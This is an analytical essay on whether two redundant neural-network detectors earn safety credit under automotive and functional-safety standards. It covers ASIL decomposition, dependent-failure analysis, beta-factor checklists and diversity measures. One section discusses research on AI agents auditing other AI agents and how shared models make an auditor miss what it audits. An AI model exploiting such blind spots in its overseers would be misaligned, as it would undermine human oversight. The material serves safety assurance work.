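According to its introduction, PAS 8800 does not set more detailed requirements because the uses of AI in cars vary widely and the technology changes quickly. The committee therefore considered it impossible to prescribe process or product characteristics that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Instead, each project has to build its own assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI is safe enough. In Hawkins's stop-sign example, the 95% requirement applies only to that system.

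PAS 8800 extends two existing standards. For malfunctions it builds on ISO 26262, and for functional insufficiencies on ISO 21448.

For redundancy, the introduction to PAS 8800 refers to TR 5469, whose architectural patterns PAS 8800 adapts to road vehicles. Clause 10.5 has about four pages of examples of architectural and development measures, and Annex G, which is advisory, has about fifteen more. Clause 13, on safety analysis, includes a part on analysis based on test results, where a joint test of two networks would fit. Clause 8.6 covers the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. No heading in the contents list mentions diversity, independence or common causes, although the text under the headings may.

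Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, describe the architectural guidance in PAS 8800 as generic and say developers should adapt it to the hazards and failure modes of each application. They argue that a single learned component can reach only the lower levels of safety integrity, so most critical systems also need architectural measures. These include two or more dissimilar learned components with voting, a learned component paired with a conventional one, and checks against other sources of information such as maps and satellite positioning.

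According to Thomas and Conrad, the German railway project safe.trAIn considers failure on 1% of demands an appropriate target for an obstacle detection system. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of obstacles and the train brakes if either detects one. The pair's failure rate depends on how often both miss the same obstacle, which a drawing of the system does not show. The pair meets the target if the second detector misses at most 20% of the obstacles that the first misses. If it misses 60% of them, as tests by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest it might, the pair fails on 3% of demands. If the errors were independent, the pair would fail on only 0.25%.

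### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 requires a safety case, similar to the assurance argument in PAS 8800 but covering the whole product. The developer must respond to long lists of prompts, each naming a topic or hazard that the argument should address or justify leaving out. The standard does not set an acceptable level of risk, and an assessor judges whether the argument is coherent and supported by its evidence.

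An advantage of this approach over a points total is that a good prompt about shared training data would force the developer to write down something an assessor can challenge. Under a points total, a developer who forgets about shared data can still score highly for separate cabinets. However, a fluent paragraph about independence may satisfy an inexperienced assessor. How well UL 4600 works for two learned channels depends on the wording of its prompts on redundancy, common causes and machine learning, which an assessor would need to check in the full text.

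### The TS 22440 series in 2026

The TS 22440 project began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, and now has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Experts from the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for functional safety are working on the series together, according to BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a proposal for the guidance part. This may help the series address common-cause failures, since the functional safety committee has decades of experience with them.

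According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, the requirements in Part 1 are for use together with the existing functional safety standards, so they will not replace IEC 61508 or its Annex D. All three parts cover "architectures" for AI in safety functions, but their published scopes do not mention redundancy, diversity or common-cause failure.

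The latest recorded stage is that of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. The experts still have to address the comments and approve a final text, and these schedules often slip. For example, Egawa and Mariani expected TR 5469 in the summer of 2023, but it appeared in January 2024.

ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision too, and a list of new projects from ISO (2026) includes a proposed Part 1 on definitions and concepts. Assessors who cite its current clause numbers may soon have to update those references.

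### Is the missing score prudence or a gap?

There are good reasons not to provide a score. A learned component's misses are systematic, so their frequency depends on which inputs arrive, and a general table cannot account for that. The NRC does not use a beta factor for latent design defects either. Committees published the weights in Annex D and the nuclear score without data, and engineers have used them for decades while reviewers keep asking where they came from. According to PAS 8800, the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements, and this reason applies even more strongly to numerical weights.

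But prudence doesn't fully explain what is missing, because TR 5469 does give quantitative guidance for a single network. It recommends deriving the size of the test set from the target failure rate and stating a confidence interval for the error. For two networks, it calls for the absence of common-cause failures but gives no rate, sample size or confidence level. Under that wording, one assessor could reject every pair because nobody can demonstrate absence, and another could accept a pair after a short simulation that happened to contain no joint misses.

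Thomas and Conrad report that no industry has universally accepted rules for safety-critical systems with machine learning, and that studies partly disagree on how safe a train's perception should be. An assessor therefore has to choose both the safety target and the way to show that a pair of detectors meets it, so the result can depend on who does the assessment.

I think the committees were right to leave out a table of points, but they should have included a procedure for measuring how often the two components fail together. A joint test on labelled inputs needs no invented point values, and a standard could require a confidence interval for the result and a list of the conditions covered. Such a test would be expensive for a pair that rarely fails together, which may be one reason a committee with many industrial members would hesitate to require it.

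## Can a safety requirement be split between two neural networks under ISO 26262?

The AI standards give no numerical credit for a second learned channel, but the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 has its own form of credit for redundancy. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, with higher grades requiring more rigorous specification, development and testing. ASIL decomposition lets the developer replace one requirement with two redundant requirements of lower grades. For two neural networks that detect pedestrians, this at best reduces the work on the software around the networks. It does not cover the pedestrians that both networks miss while everything is working as designed.

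### How a braking requirement gets its grade

Engineers rate each hazard on severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4, how often the situation arises) and controllability (C1 to C3, how hard it is for people to prevent the harm). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that combines these ratings. Only S3 with E4 and C3 gives ASIL D. Lowering one rating by one class gives ASIL C, and each further step lowers the grade again until it reaches QM (quality management), where ordinary quality processes are enough.

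In a car that drives itself through a town with nobody ready to take over, the requirement "the car shall brake for a pedestrian in its path" gets ASIL D because a collision can kill a pedestrian, people cross in front of the car on most journeys, and nobody inside can brake in time. An emergency brake in an ordinary car would get a lower grade because the driver can also brake. The evidence for the grade is a hazard analysis, which a developer of learned components can supply as easily as anyone else because it concerns the car's behaviour, not the technology behind it.

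Lower-level requirements inherit this grade. One that serves several higher-level requirements takes the highest ASIL among them (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018). Without decomposition, both pedestrian detectors would have to be developed to ASIL D.

### The permitted splits

Microchip's *Rationale*, part of a chipmaker's documentation, lists the splits that ISO 26262 allows:

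| Original grade | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The letter in brackets records the original grade, so B(D) is a grade B requirement that came from a grade D one. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, the grades of the two parts always add up to the original grade. A developer can also split a requirement again. A table from No Magic, a maker of modelling software, allows B(D) to become A(D) + A(D), so four A(D) requirements could in principle replace one D.

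Decomposition relaxes requirements only for systematic failures, such as software bugs. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), by engineers who helped develop the standard, explains that the method is not meant to lower the ASIL of hardware for random failures, and that companies have not always used it as intended. The chips in the pedestrian example would still have to meet the ASIL D limit on random faults.

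The developer could assign "request braking for a pedestrian in the car's path" to each network at B(D), and let either request apply the brakes. But the car also needs a requirement not to brake without cause, and Abbaspour and colleagues give some types of unintended braking as examples of ASIL C. The networks are not redundant for that requirement, because a false alarm from either one stops the car. Both would inherit ASIL C, so the split into B and B would save less work than expected. Braking only when both networks agree would solve this problem, but then a missed detection by either one would be enough for the car to hit the pedestrian.

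### Two conditions for a split

Each of the two new requirements has to satisfy the original by itself, and the parts that implement them have to be sufficiently independent.

An FS Micro blog post about a 2012 paper by Ward and Crozier gives an example that fails both conditions. An engineer splits the steering requirement between the front and rear wheels. Decomposition requires each set of wheels to meet the full steering requirement on its own, but if the front wheels jam at full left lock, the rear wheels cannot keep the car on course. The two sets are also not independent, because one electronic control unit commands both.

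Two pedestrian detectors do better on the first condition, at least in principle, because each is assigned the whole task. Independence is harder to achieve. Sari and Reuss (2019) state in *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* that without it, both requirements return to the original ASIL.

Two identical channels fail this condition for systematic faults, since any bug is in both programs from the start.

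### The analysis of dependent failures

The developer must support the claim of independence with a dependent failure analysis. This covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one channel's failure makes the other fail. The 2018 edition of Part 9 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* added guidance on this analysis and has an advisory annex on finding dependent failures. According to unsigned web notes also titled *ASIL Decomposition*, engineers list the possible initiators, trace how each could reach both channels, and record a countermeasure.

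An analysis of the two pedestrian detectors might include these entries:

| Initiator | How it reaches both networks | Evidence the developer can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a shared power supply | Both computers shut down | Circuit diagrams and tests with one supply disconnected |
| Bug in a shared image library | Both networks receive distorted images | Two separate libraries, or one library developed to ASIL D |
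| Network A overloads the data bus | Network B's braking request arrives late | Reserved capacity for each channel, and load tests |
| Mislabelled training images | Both networks learn the same mistake | A list of data sources, which may be incomplete |
| Pedestrian in dark clothes at night | Both cameras record a dark image | A test of how often both networks miss the same person |

The first three entries are ordinary automotive engineering, which developers of learned components can handle as well as any other developer. For the fourth, they can train the two networks on different data. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) concludes that the standard's provision for diverse software can apply to learned components, and that developers can vary both the type of model and the training set. But when Gottschalk and colleagues varied both, their networks still shared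 most of their errors, so developers need measurements to show that this countermeasure works.

No countermeasure can remove the last initiator, darkness, because the car has to drive in the dark. It is also doubtful whether ISO 26262 requires the developer to list it.

### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Part 9 excludes "the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well a system does its job when it isn't malfunctioning. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), applied the exclusion even to brakes and adaptive cruise control, which may have their own performance standards. ISO 21448 covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, such as a camera system that cannot detect an obstacle in certain light.

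The same dangerous behaviour can come under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448, depending on its cause. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, list four possible causes of a false braking manoeuvre: a null pointer error in software, a flipped bit in memory, a misclassification by a learned component and the remaining error of a tracking filter. ISO 26262 clearly covers the first two. The other two can occur in a system without any fault, and ISO 21448 covers hazards of that kind.

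Whether ISO 26262 covers a missed pedestrian depends more on the specification than on the definition of "error". Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* states that an error can result from unforeseen operating conditions as well as from a fault, which could suggest that missed pedestrians are covered. But this definition describes how errors arise in general and does not override the exclusion of nominal performance. If the specification requires the network to detect every pedestrian, any miss is a deviation and looks like a malfunction. If it allows one miss in 1,000, a single miss is normal performance. ISO 26262 assumes a full specification, but *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that perception does not have one.

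As a result, an assessor could accept a split into B(D) and B(D) after checking power supplies, libraries and data buses, even if nobody had measured how often both networks miss the same pedestrian. The manufacturer would still have to show under ISO 21448 that the remaining risk is acceptable. The danger is that somebody uses the ISO 26262 result as evidence for that.

### Must each network meet the requirement alone?

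Werling and colleagues describe the safety framework behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver watching the road. In their simplified example, radar, camera and LiDAR each have their own neural network, trained on independent data, and the car brakes if at least two of them request it. They accept that this design stops a hardware or software error in one channel from affecting the car, so the channels could reasonably have a lower ASIL.

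They nevertheless conclude that ISO 26262 does not allow the reduction. Clause 5.4.4 of Part 9 requires each channel to comply with the initial safety requirement by itself, and a channel that sometimes fails to detect an obstacle does not comply. Every channel therefore keeps its original grade, ASIL B in their example. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) proposed three or more networks with different models, data and development teams, but thought that each might still need measures at the original ASIL.

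A developer could object that clause 5.4.4 concerns the content of a requirement, not how reliably a channel meets it. Conventional ASIL B software can also contain undiscovered bugs and still be considered compliant. On this reading, each pedestrian detector complies because it is assigned the whole task, unlike the rear wheels in the steering example.

But developers have to fix a bug once they find it, whereas they release the network knowing that it will miss some pedestrians. Werling and colleagues regard ISO 26262's principle of resolving every identified error as its main limitation for automated driving. Writing a number into the requirement does not solve the problem. Suppose the car may miss at most 100 pedestrians per million. The two detectors in the earlier example each miss 999 and together miss 81, so the pair meets the limit but neither detector meets it alone. If one could,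 the second would not be necessary for performance. On BMW's reading, the clause therefore excludes exactly those pairs that need redundancy to perform well enough.

The developer could instead limit the ISO 26262 requirement to running the network correctly on every image and leave missed pedestrians to ISO 21448. Each channel can meet that requirement alone. But it no longer requires braking for pedestrians, so an assessor might reject the split. The split would also save little work. A lower ASIL relaxes the methods for conventional code, but Werling and colleagues point out that ISO/PAS 8800 does not vary its methods with the ASIL, so the training work would stay the same.

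The three-sensor design also makes it hard to claim that one channel meets the braking requirement by itself, because the car brakes only when the voter receives two requests.

### Combining software faults with missed pedestrians

Werling and colleagues suggest that a revised standard could replace the strict condition with a quantitative analysis of how software faults and performance limits interact. ISO lists Part 9 of the standard as due for revision.

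A simple version of the analysis is possible for the two pedestrian detectors. Write p for the miss rate of one working detector, J for the rate at which two working detectors both miss, and q for the probability that an undetected software fault has disabled a given channel when a pedestrian appears. If the faults in the two channels are independent,

P(car does not brake) = (1 − q)² × J + 2q(1 − q) × p + q²

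The first term applies when both channels work, the second when only one works, and the third when neither works. The table uses the earlier pairs, in which p is 999 per million.

| Probability that a channel is disabled (q) | Detectors with the same hard images: misses per million | Detectors with separate hard images: misses per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 0.19 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81 | 0.40 |
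| 1 in 1,000 | 84 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 199 | 120 |

For the detectors with the same hard images, reducing q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 hardly changes the result, so stricter software development would add little safety. This supports the case for a lower ASIL. For the detectors with separate hard images, the same reduction in q cuts misses by a factor of eight. The quality of the surrounding software therefore matters more when the networks complement each other better.

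An assessor could use this analysis only if the committee agreed on a value of q for each ASIL, and the field has so far avoided such numbers. Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically, and that standards prescribe development methods instead.

### Separate encoders in one transformer

Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems*, propose building redundancy into a single large network. Each type of sensor has its own encoder, which turns raw data into a list of numbers. A transformer combines these lists, and other parts of the network use the result to detect objects or steer. Kirchner and colleagues say that the independence of the encoders "structurally parallels" the ISO 26262 requirement for freedom from common-cause failures.

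The comparison is reasonable for a sensor failure. If the camera stops working, the LiDAR encoder still produces useful data, and the car might continue with reduced performance. But ISO 26262 requires independence along the whole path that satisfies the requirement. Here all the encoders feed one transformer, so bad weights in it affect every sensor's contribution, and no encoder can request braking by itself.

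Kirchner and colleagues also compare the fusion inside the transformer to a hardware voter. A voter suits this role because it is simple. In BMW's example, developers apply the full ASIL B methods to the voter, including tests that execute every line and branch of its code. A learned fusion stage has no comparable logic to inspect, and it would have to meet the original ASIL because every channel depends on it.

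The proposed implementation is less independent than the general design. It projects the LiDAR points onto the camera's image plane, fills in the gaps and aligns the result with the camera image. A single vision transformer then processes the combined data. The only separate encoder handles text, such as navigation requests from the driver. Kirchner and colleagues present an untested concept and leave the verification of independence to future work. Until then, independence is a design goal and does not support a lower ASIL.

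### Extending the analysis to performance limits

Sari and Reuss instead apply decomposition to the whole chain from sensors through perception to decisions, and propose ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings that ISO 21448 covers. The same analysis would then include darkness and shared training data as well as power supplies.

A single list seems the most useful of the proposals, because both standards already require an argument about independence and it makes omissions easier to see. But a longer list does not make the channels independent. Although engineers can remove a shared power supply, they can often only measure the effect of a shared weakness. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and LiDAR software both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects from the background, so both may miss a stopped car even though the sensors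 differ.

Their method for finding such factors could form part of an extended analysis. Engineers list conditions that might affect detection, then run planned experiments to see which do. In an example with artificial data, the angle of a vehicle blocking the lane affected the detection distance only at higher speeds. Changing one condition at a time over 100 test runs missed this effect because the angle was varied only at low speed. Testing all 16 combinations of four conditions in 96 runs revealed it. Engineers who consider darkness, distance and clothing separately in a dependent failure analysis could miss a harmful combination in the same way.

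Werling and colleagues also advise keeping a weak factor in the model if it affects several redundant channels. A condition that slightly degrades both pedestrian detectors could matter more than a condition that greatly degrades only one. Gleirscher and colleagues go further for their train detector and require a statistical test of independence even if one channel uses no AI.

### Does redundancy reduce road testing?

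ISO 21448 also permits less test driving as credit for redundancy. Betschinske and colleagues explain that a developer can set separate, easier targets for redundant channels if one working channel is enough to keep the function safe. The developer must first analyse the channels for shared failure modes, then either show that they are independent or include the dependence in the statistics. One of the models they mention allows the probability of a sensor error to vary between situations, much as the difficulty function does.

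Gottschalk and colleagues calculated that splitting the requirement could greatly reduce the number of labelled images needed for testing. To show with 95% confidence that a pair of networks jointly misses no more than one pedestrian per million, the pair must be tested on 3 million pedestrians without a joint miss. If the networks were independent, each would need only 3,000 pedestrians, although the combined confidence could fall to 90%.

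If the second network repeats 10% of the first one's misses, each is allowed to miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000, and testing each takes 300,000 pedestrians. The developer also has to show that the overlap is no more than 10%, which takes 29 misses by the first network, none of them repeated by the second. At one miss per 100,000 pedestrians, collecting 29 misses takes 2.9 million pedestrians, so splitting the requirement barely reduces the testing.

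Betschinske and colleagues are therefore right to make independence a condition, but showing that it holds can take as much work as the test it replaces. Test-track experiments could produce missed detections faster, provided the staged scenes represent what happens on the road. Assuming that sensors fail independently because they differ is risky. In a first estimate, Werling and colleagues made this assumption for their three sensors and calculated 11 missed pedestrians per million. If the third sensor also missed 10% of the pedestrians that the second one missed, the result would be about 205 per million.

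The main example in Betschinske and colleagues' paper is unintended braking by an emergency brake. Two detectors that can each apply the brakes would not qualify for the reduction in this case, because both must work correctly to avoid a false stop.

### Giving the whole grade to a monitor

The split into D(D) and QM(D) avoids most of these problems. Morikawa and Matsubara describe a design in which a safety monitor takes the original ASIL and the learned component counts as not safety-related. The monitor must be sufficiently independent of the network, and engineers must analyse common-cause and cascading failures between them. The network's developer does not have to supply ASIL D evidence for it, and the monitor can be conventional software that engineers know how to verify.

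The monitor still has to meet the braking requirement by itself. The guarantee for Bansal and colleagues' LiDAR algorithm covers stationary obstacles but not a pedestrian who steps into the car's path. The developer would have to either extend the guarantee or restrict the car to slower speeds or roads without pedestrians. Otherwise, the car would rely on a QM-rated network to protect those pedestrians.

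Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm warn against treating a QM rating as proof that a component is harmless. They analysed a system that lets the driver take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The safety goal for unintended activation was rated only QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible. But a learned component could wrongly classify a road as suitable, and the driver might let go when the car needed steering. The ISO 21448 analysis rated this hazard S2 and C2, which requires an assessment of the remaining risk. Similarly, a pedestrian detector rated QM would be exempt from the ASIL methods, but its manufacturer would still need to show how many pedestrians the network and the monitor miss together.

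## Which scoring items specific to machine learning have been proposed, and can they be validated?

An assessor with two learned channels would benefit from a checklist that covers training data and pretrained weights as well as cabinets and cables. Researchers have proposed several such items, and one group has attached beta factors to its scale. But no complete scored checklist for redundant learned channels seems to exist, and the scores proposed so far are based on judgement or borrowed figures.

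### Thirty-three extra questions

Engineers have often adapted the hardware method. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, identifies 20 models. Nine, including one tailored to space launch vehicles, depend on experts grading a system's defences and need no failure records.

Govardhan Rao and colleagues then extended the IEC method. They collected questions from older checklists, removed duplicates and grouped the rest under ten defences. Their list has 70 questions, 33 more than Annex D, and most of the new ones concern people and programmable controllers. For example, the longer list covers whether the people who install, inspect and test the system have learned about common-cause failures.

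Scoring is simpler than in Annex D. A yes counts 1 and a no counts 0, and a question that does not apply also counts 1. The total for each defence then determines its points:

| Score for the defence | Level of support | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks | High | 1 |
| Half marks or more | Medium | 5 |
| Less than half | Low | 10 |

The beta factor is

β = (sum of points / 100) × M

where 100 is the worst possible sum for ten defences. M depends on the company's safety culture, and is 10% if it is strong, 20% if moderate and 30% if poor.

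The test case is an invented pressure protection system with three sensors, in a company with a strong safety culture. Govardhan Rao and colleagues answered the questions for only one defence, separation, which got full marks because eleven answers were yes and the other four questions did not apply. For the other nine defences, they assumed half marks on the sensor questions. One defence scored high, seven medium and two low, giving 56 points and a β of 5.6%. The example shows that an engineer can carry out the calculation, but it cannot show that 5.6% is right, because an invented system has no failure record.

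The IEC updated the software part of its standard in 2024, but Govardhan Rao points out that the beta method did not change. The new formula is easier to extend, and Govardhan Rao and colleagues suggest that users add defences for emerging technologies such as AI. But adding an eleventh defence for training data would change the result very little. If the two channels in the example got the worst level for it, the sum would rise to 66 out of 110 and β to 6.0%. With the best level, β would be 5.2%. The formula also cannot produce a β above 30%, while the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested shared at least 60% of their errors. Averaging over defences makes sense when many causes each contribute a little, but two networks can have one shared cause that outweighs all the others.

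A nuclear study, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), handles this better by scoring software and hardware in separate tables. It uses the example of a digital safety system whose redundant processors all run the same software. One group of processors gets a β of 12.3% for hardware failures and 56.8% for software failures. In the software table, the points for redundancy and diversity range from 24 to 23,976, so a lack of diversity can dominate the total. The 56.8% still comes from a scoring table, not a count of failures. But separate hardware and software scores would suit learned channels, because good cabling could no longer compensate for shared training data.

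### Proposals for learned components

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) comes closest to proposing a scored item. It grades how much an AI agent has in common with the AI agent that audits it. An auditor that misses what the audited agent missed is a redundant channel that fails on the same input.

In their model, each shared component, such as the underlying model or the tools, has some probability of making both systems fail for the same reason. Write γ for the probability that at least one shared component does so. Otherwise each system fails separately with probability q. The failure rate of one system is then

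p = γ + (1 − γ)q

and β is γ/p. Nobody can yet estimate the probability for each component, as Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge, so they assign one β to each grade. The last column assumes that each system alone misses 10% of faults.

| Grade | What the two systems share | β | Share of the first system's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Model family and version, prompts, tools and hosting | 0.90 | 9.9% |
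| 1 | Tools, safety filters or hosting, but not the model version | 0.70 | 29.0% |
| 2 | At most a cloud provider | 0.46 | 50.9% |
| 3 | No learned component and no data path, with origins disclosed | 0.05 | 85.9% |

The grade 2 value has some empirical support. In an earlier study, nine AI judges from seven model families carried about as much information as two independent ones, which corresponds to a β of about 0.46. Those judges scored written answers, so Ghanem and Al-Bander call the transfer to auditing indicative. The grade 3 value has weaker support. They took it from the top of IEC 61508's range for diverse electronics, and it assumes a conventional verifier alongside models from different vendors. They calculate that β could remain at 0.46 for faults the verifier does not help with.

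The values for grades 0 and 1 are declared, but results from two same-model agents in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* give some support for the grade 0 value. The agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of missions, and both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent. Each agent therefore failed on about 95% of the missions that the other failed, though both failed far more often than a safety component could be allowed to.

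Using different vendors reduced the dependence between agents' failures but did not remove it. The association was weakest between agents from different vendors working in parallel, and even there the odds of one agent failing were about 18.5 times as high when the other failed.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also cap a pair of models at grade 1 if a developer will not disclose where its model came from.

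Other proposals name items without scoring them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides common ancestry into several dimensions, including pretraining data, model lineage, and vendor. Using models from different vendors also makes their lineages partly different, but vendors typically train on overlapping public data. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) pairs each kind of difference with the fault it should address. Different training sets are meant to guard against corrupted data, and different sensor chains against inputs where one network is weak. The white paper treats it as an open challenge to estimate how many shared faults these differences prevent.

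*Different Models, Shared Failures* (2026), on software that outlines structures in medical images, offers a way to measure the effect of common ancestry. It takes eleven pretrained networks and trains four separate output stages on each, which allows a comparison of channels with the same pretrained weights and channels with different ones. It then converts the correlation between failures, ρ, into an effective size, which is the number of independent channels that would carry as much information as the n correlated ones:

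effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of 0.60, three networks count as 1.36 independent networks and a hundred count as 1.66. The figure never exceeds 1/ρ, or 1.67, however many networks the designer adds.

The following illustrative list combines items from these proposals. Nobody has tested it as a checklist, and its items have no point values because the evidence does not support any particular numbers.

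| Question | Source of the idea | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Did both networks use the same training images or labelling rules? | *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* | Separate images lowered the correlation for Gottschalk and colleagues but did not reduce joint errors |
| Do both descend from the same pretrained weights? | *Builder, Defender, Breaker* | Two agents on one model repeated about 95% of each other's failures |
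| Do the channels use different sensors? | *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* | Different views of an object lowered the correlation for Gottschalk and colleagues |
| Do both rely on the same outside data, such as a map? | *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* | A wrong entry reaches every model that reads it |
| Is the origin of either model unknown? | Ghanem and Al-Bander | Two language models with no publicly known connection gave nearly identical wrong answers |
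| On new images, what share of one network's misses does the other repeat? | Most of the sources above | This is the quantity that the other questions try to predict |

### Measuring how two models differ

The last question calls for a measurement, and there are many to choose from. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures of how differently a group of classifiers behaves. Several of them need only a table of four counts. Suppose two detectors process the same 1,000 pedestrians:

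| | B finds the pedestrian | B misses the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| **A finds the pedestrian** | a = 930 | b = 30 |
| **A misses the pedestrian** | c = 20 | d = 20 |

The disagreement rate is the share of pedestrians that exactly one detector finds, (b + c)/1,000, or 5%. The double-fault rate is the share that both miss, d/1,000, or 2%. The Q-statistic compares the cases in which the detectors agree with those in which they differ:

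Q = (ad − bc) / (ad + bc) = (18,600 − 600) / (18,600 + 600) = 0.94

Q is 0 if the detectors miss pedestrians independently, 1 if one detector misses only pedestrians that the other also misses, and negative if they tend to miss different pedestrians.

A second, less accurate pair has a = 760, b = 110, c = 100 and d = 30. The table compares the two pairs. Beta is the double-fault rate divided by the average miss rate of one detector.

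| Measure | First pair | Second pair | Which pair looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate (higher is more diverse) | 5% | 21% | Second |
| Q-statistic (lower is more diverse) | 0.94 | 0.35 | Second |
| Correlation of errors | 0.42 | 0.10 | Second |
| Beta | 44% | 22% | Second |
| Share of the gain expected from independence | 58% | 90% | Second |
| Double-fault rate | 2.0% | 3.0% | First |

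If either detector can apply the brakes, the car fails to brake for 20 pedestrians with the first pair and 30 with the second. The second pair is more dangerous, yet it scores better on five of the six measures. Beta is also misleading here, because it must be multiplied by the miss rate of a single detector to give the miss rate of the system.

The fifth row adapts redundancy effectiveness, a measure from *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. The paper reports it together with the reliability of the whole system, because weak programs that fail separately can score well on redundancy effectiveness and still make an unreliable system.

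### How well the measures predicted accuracy

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested whether the ten measures predict how much a team of classifiers improves on its best member. In artificial data, where all members were about equally accurate and every pair was about equally dependent, the measures predicted the improvement with rank correlations of at least 0.93.

The relationship weakened when they let the pairs of classifiers differ. They generated all 563 possible teams of three classifiers that are each right on 18 of 30 objects. Most of the measures then had a correlation of about 0.5 with majority-vote accuracy. In one team, the members' errors were negatively correlated on average, which should be ideal, but the majority was right on only 17 objects, one fewer than each member alone.

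The relationship mostly disappeared with real data. Kuncheva and Whitaker divided ten measurements of breast tumours among three classifiers in every possible way for two sets of group sizes, and trained 14,700 teams. The correlations between the measures and the gain from majority voting ranged from 0.17 to 0.38 in absolute value, and they concluded that the measures had "no useful predictive value" in this experiment. They cautioned that voting improved little on the best classifier in any case and that each team had only three members. They still thought that designers were right to aim for diversity, and that the difficulty was in measuring it.

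Shipp and Kuncheva tested ten diversity measures against ten ways of combining three classifiers. Only the double-fault rate and the variance across objects in the share of classifiers that are right correlated reasonably well with majority voting. The second is a sample version of the variance of the difficulty function. They were not surprised, because both measures are indirectly linked to the team's accuracy.

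The coding agents that Ron and colleagues tested are a more recent warning against giving points for a different model or programming language.

These weak correlations matter less when either of two detectors can apply the brakes. The pair fails exactly when both miss, so the double-fault rate is the pair's failure rate rather than a predictor of it.

Three detectors with 2oo3 voting are harder to assess from pairs. The vote fails if at least two detectors miss, and the probability of that is

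J_AB + J_AC + J_BC − 2 × J_ABC

where J_AB is the probability that A and B both miss, and J_ABC that all three do. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who credit the point to Toeda, show that results for pairs do not determine the result for three. They compare two models in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and each pair misses 4.94%. If the shared misses come from faults that defeat every reviewer, all three miss 4.65%. If difficulty varies smoothly between faults, all three miss 3.20%. With the formula above, 2oo3 voting would fail on 5.5% of faults in the first model and 8.4% in the second. An assessor therefore has to count triple misses directly.

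### Counting joint errors instead of scoring

The checklist may be unnecessary if joint errors can be counted. Hardware engineers needed one because joint failures are too rare to observe. With a β of 10%, the two shut-off valves in the earlier example would have a common-cause failure about once in 540 years. For two pedestrian detectors, engineers can run both on 100,000 labelled images before installation and count their joint misses. A score based on training data and vendors would be a poor substitute for that count.

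The objection to relying on the count is that the test images may lack the conditions that matter most. Suppose both detectors miss 20 pedestrians per million in the test data. One pedestrian in 1,000 on the road is in a situation that the test data do not contain, and there both detectors miss 10%. The joint miss rate in service is then

0.999 × 20 + 0.001 × 100,000 ≈ 120 per million

or six times the measured rate. Collecting more images of the same kind would only make the 20 more precise. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* makes a related distinction between judges that fail together everywhere and judges that fail together on a vulnerable subgroup. An average over all test cases can hide the second kind even if the subgroup is present.

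A scoring question about training data has some value. If both networks learned from the same images and none of those show snow, an engineer has reason to expect the networks to miss the same objects in snow, even without testing them there. But assigning points to that question requires data on joint failures in conditions like snow, and those data are missing.

It would be reasonable to base credit on measurement and use the scoring questions only to limit it. A pair with a measured β of 5% would get credit for that value only under the tested conditions. An unfavourable answer about shared data or unknown origins would cap the credit under other conditions or help the assessor choose which conditions to test next. The grade limit for undisclosed origins already works this way. Favourable answers would add no credit, because two networks with separate training data can still share most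 of their errors.

### What would validate an item

Even a cap should be based on something, and an experiment could test whether an item deserves its place. The main steps would be:

1. Train many pairs of networks that differ in the item under test, for example pairs with the same pretrained weights and pairs with different ones, and keep everything else equal.
2. Fix the score of every pair before anyone tests it.
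3. Measure joint misses under ordinary conditions and under conditions that no network met in training, such as snow, another country or a new camera.
4. Check whether the score predicts joint misses in the changed conditions better than the joint misses in ordinary conditions do.

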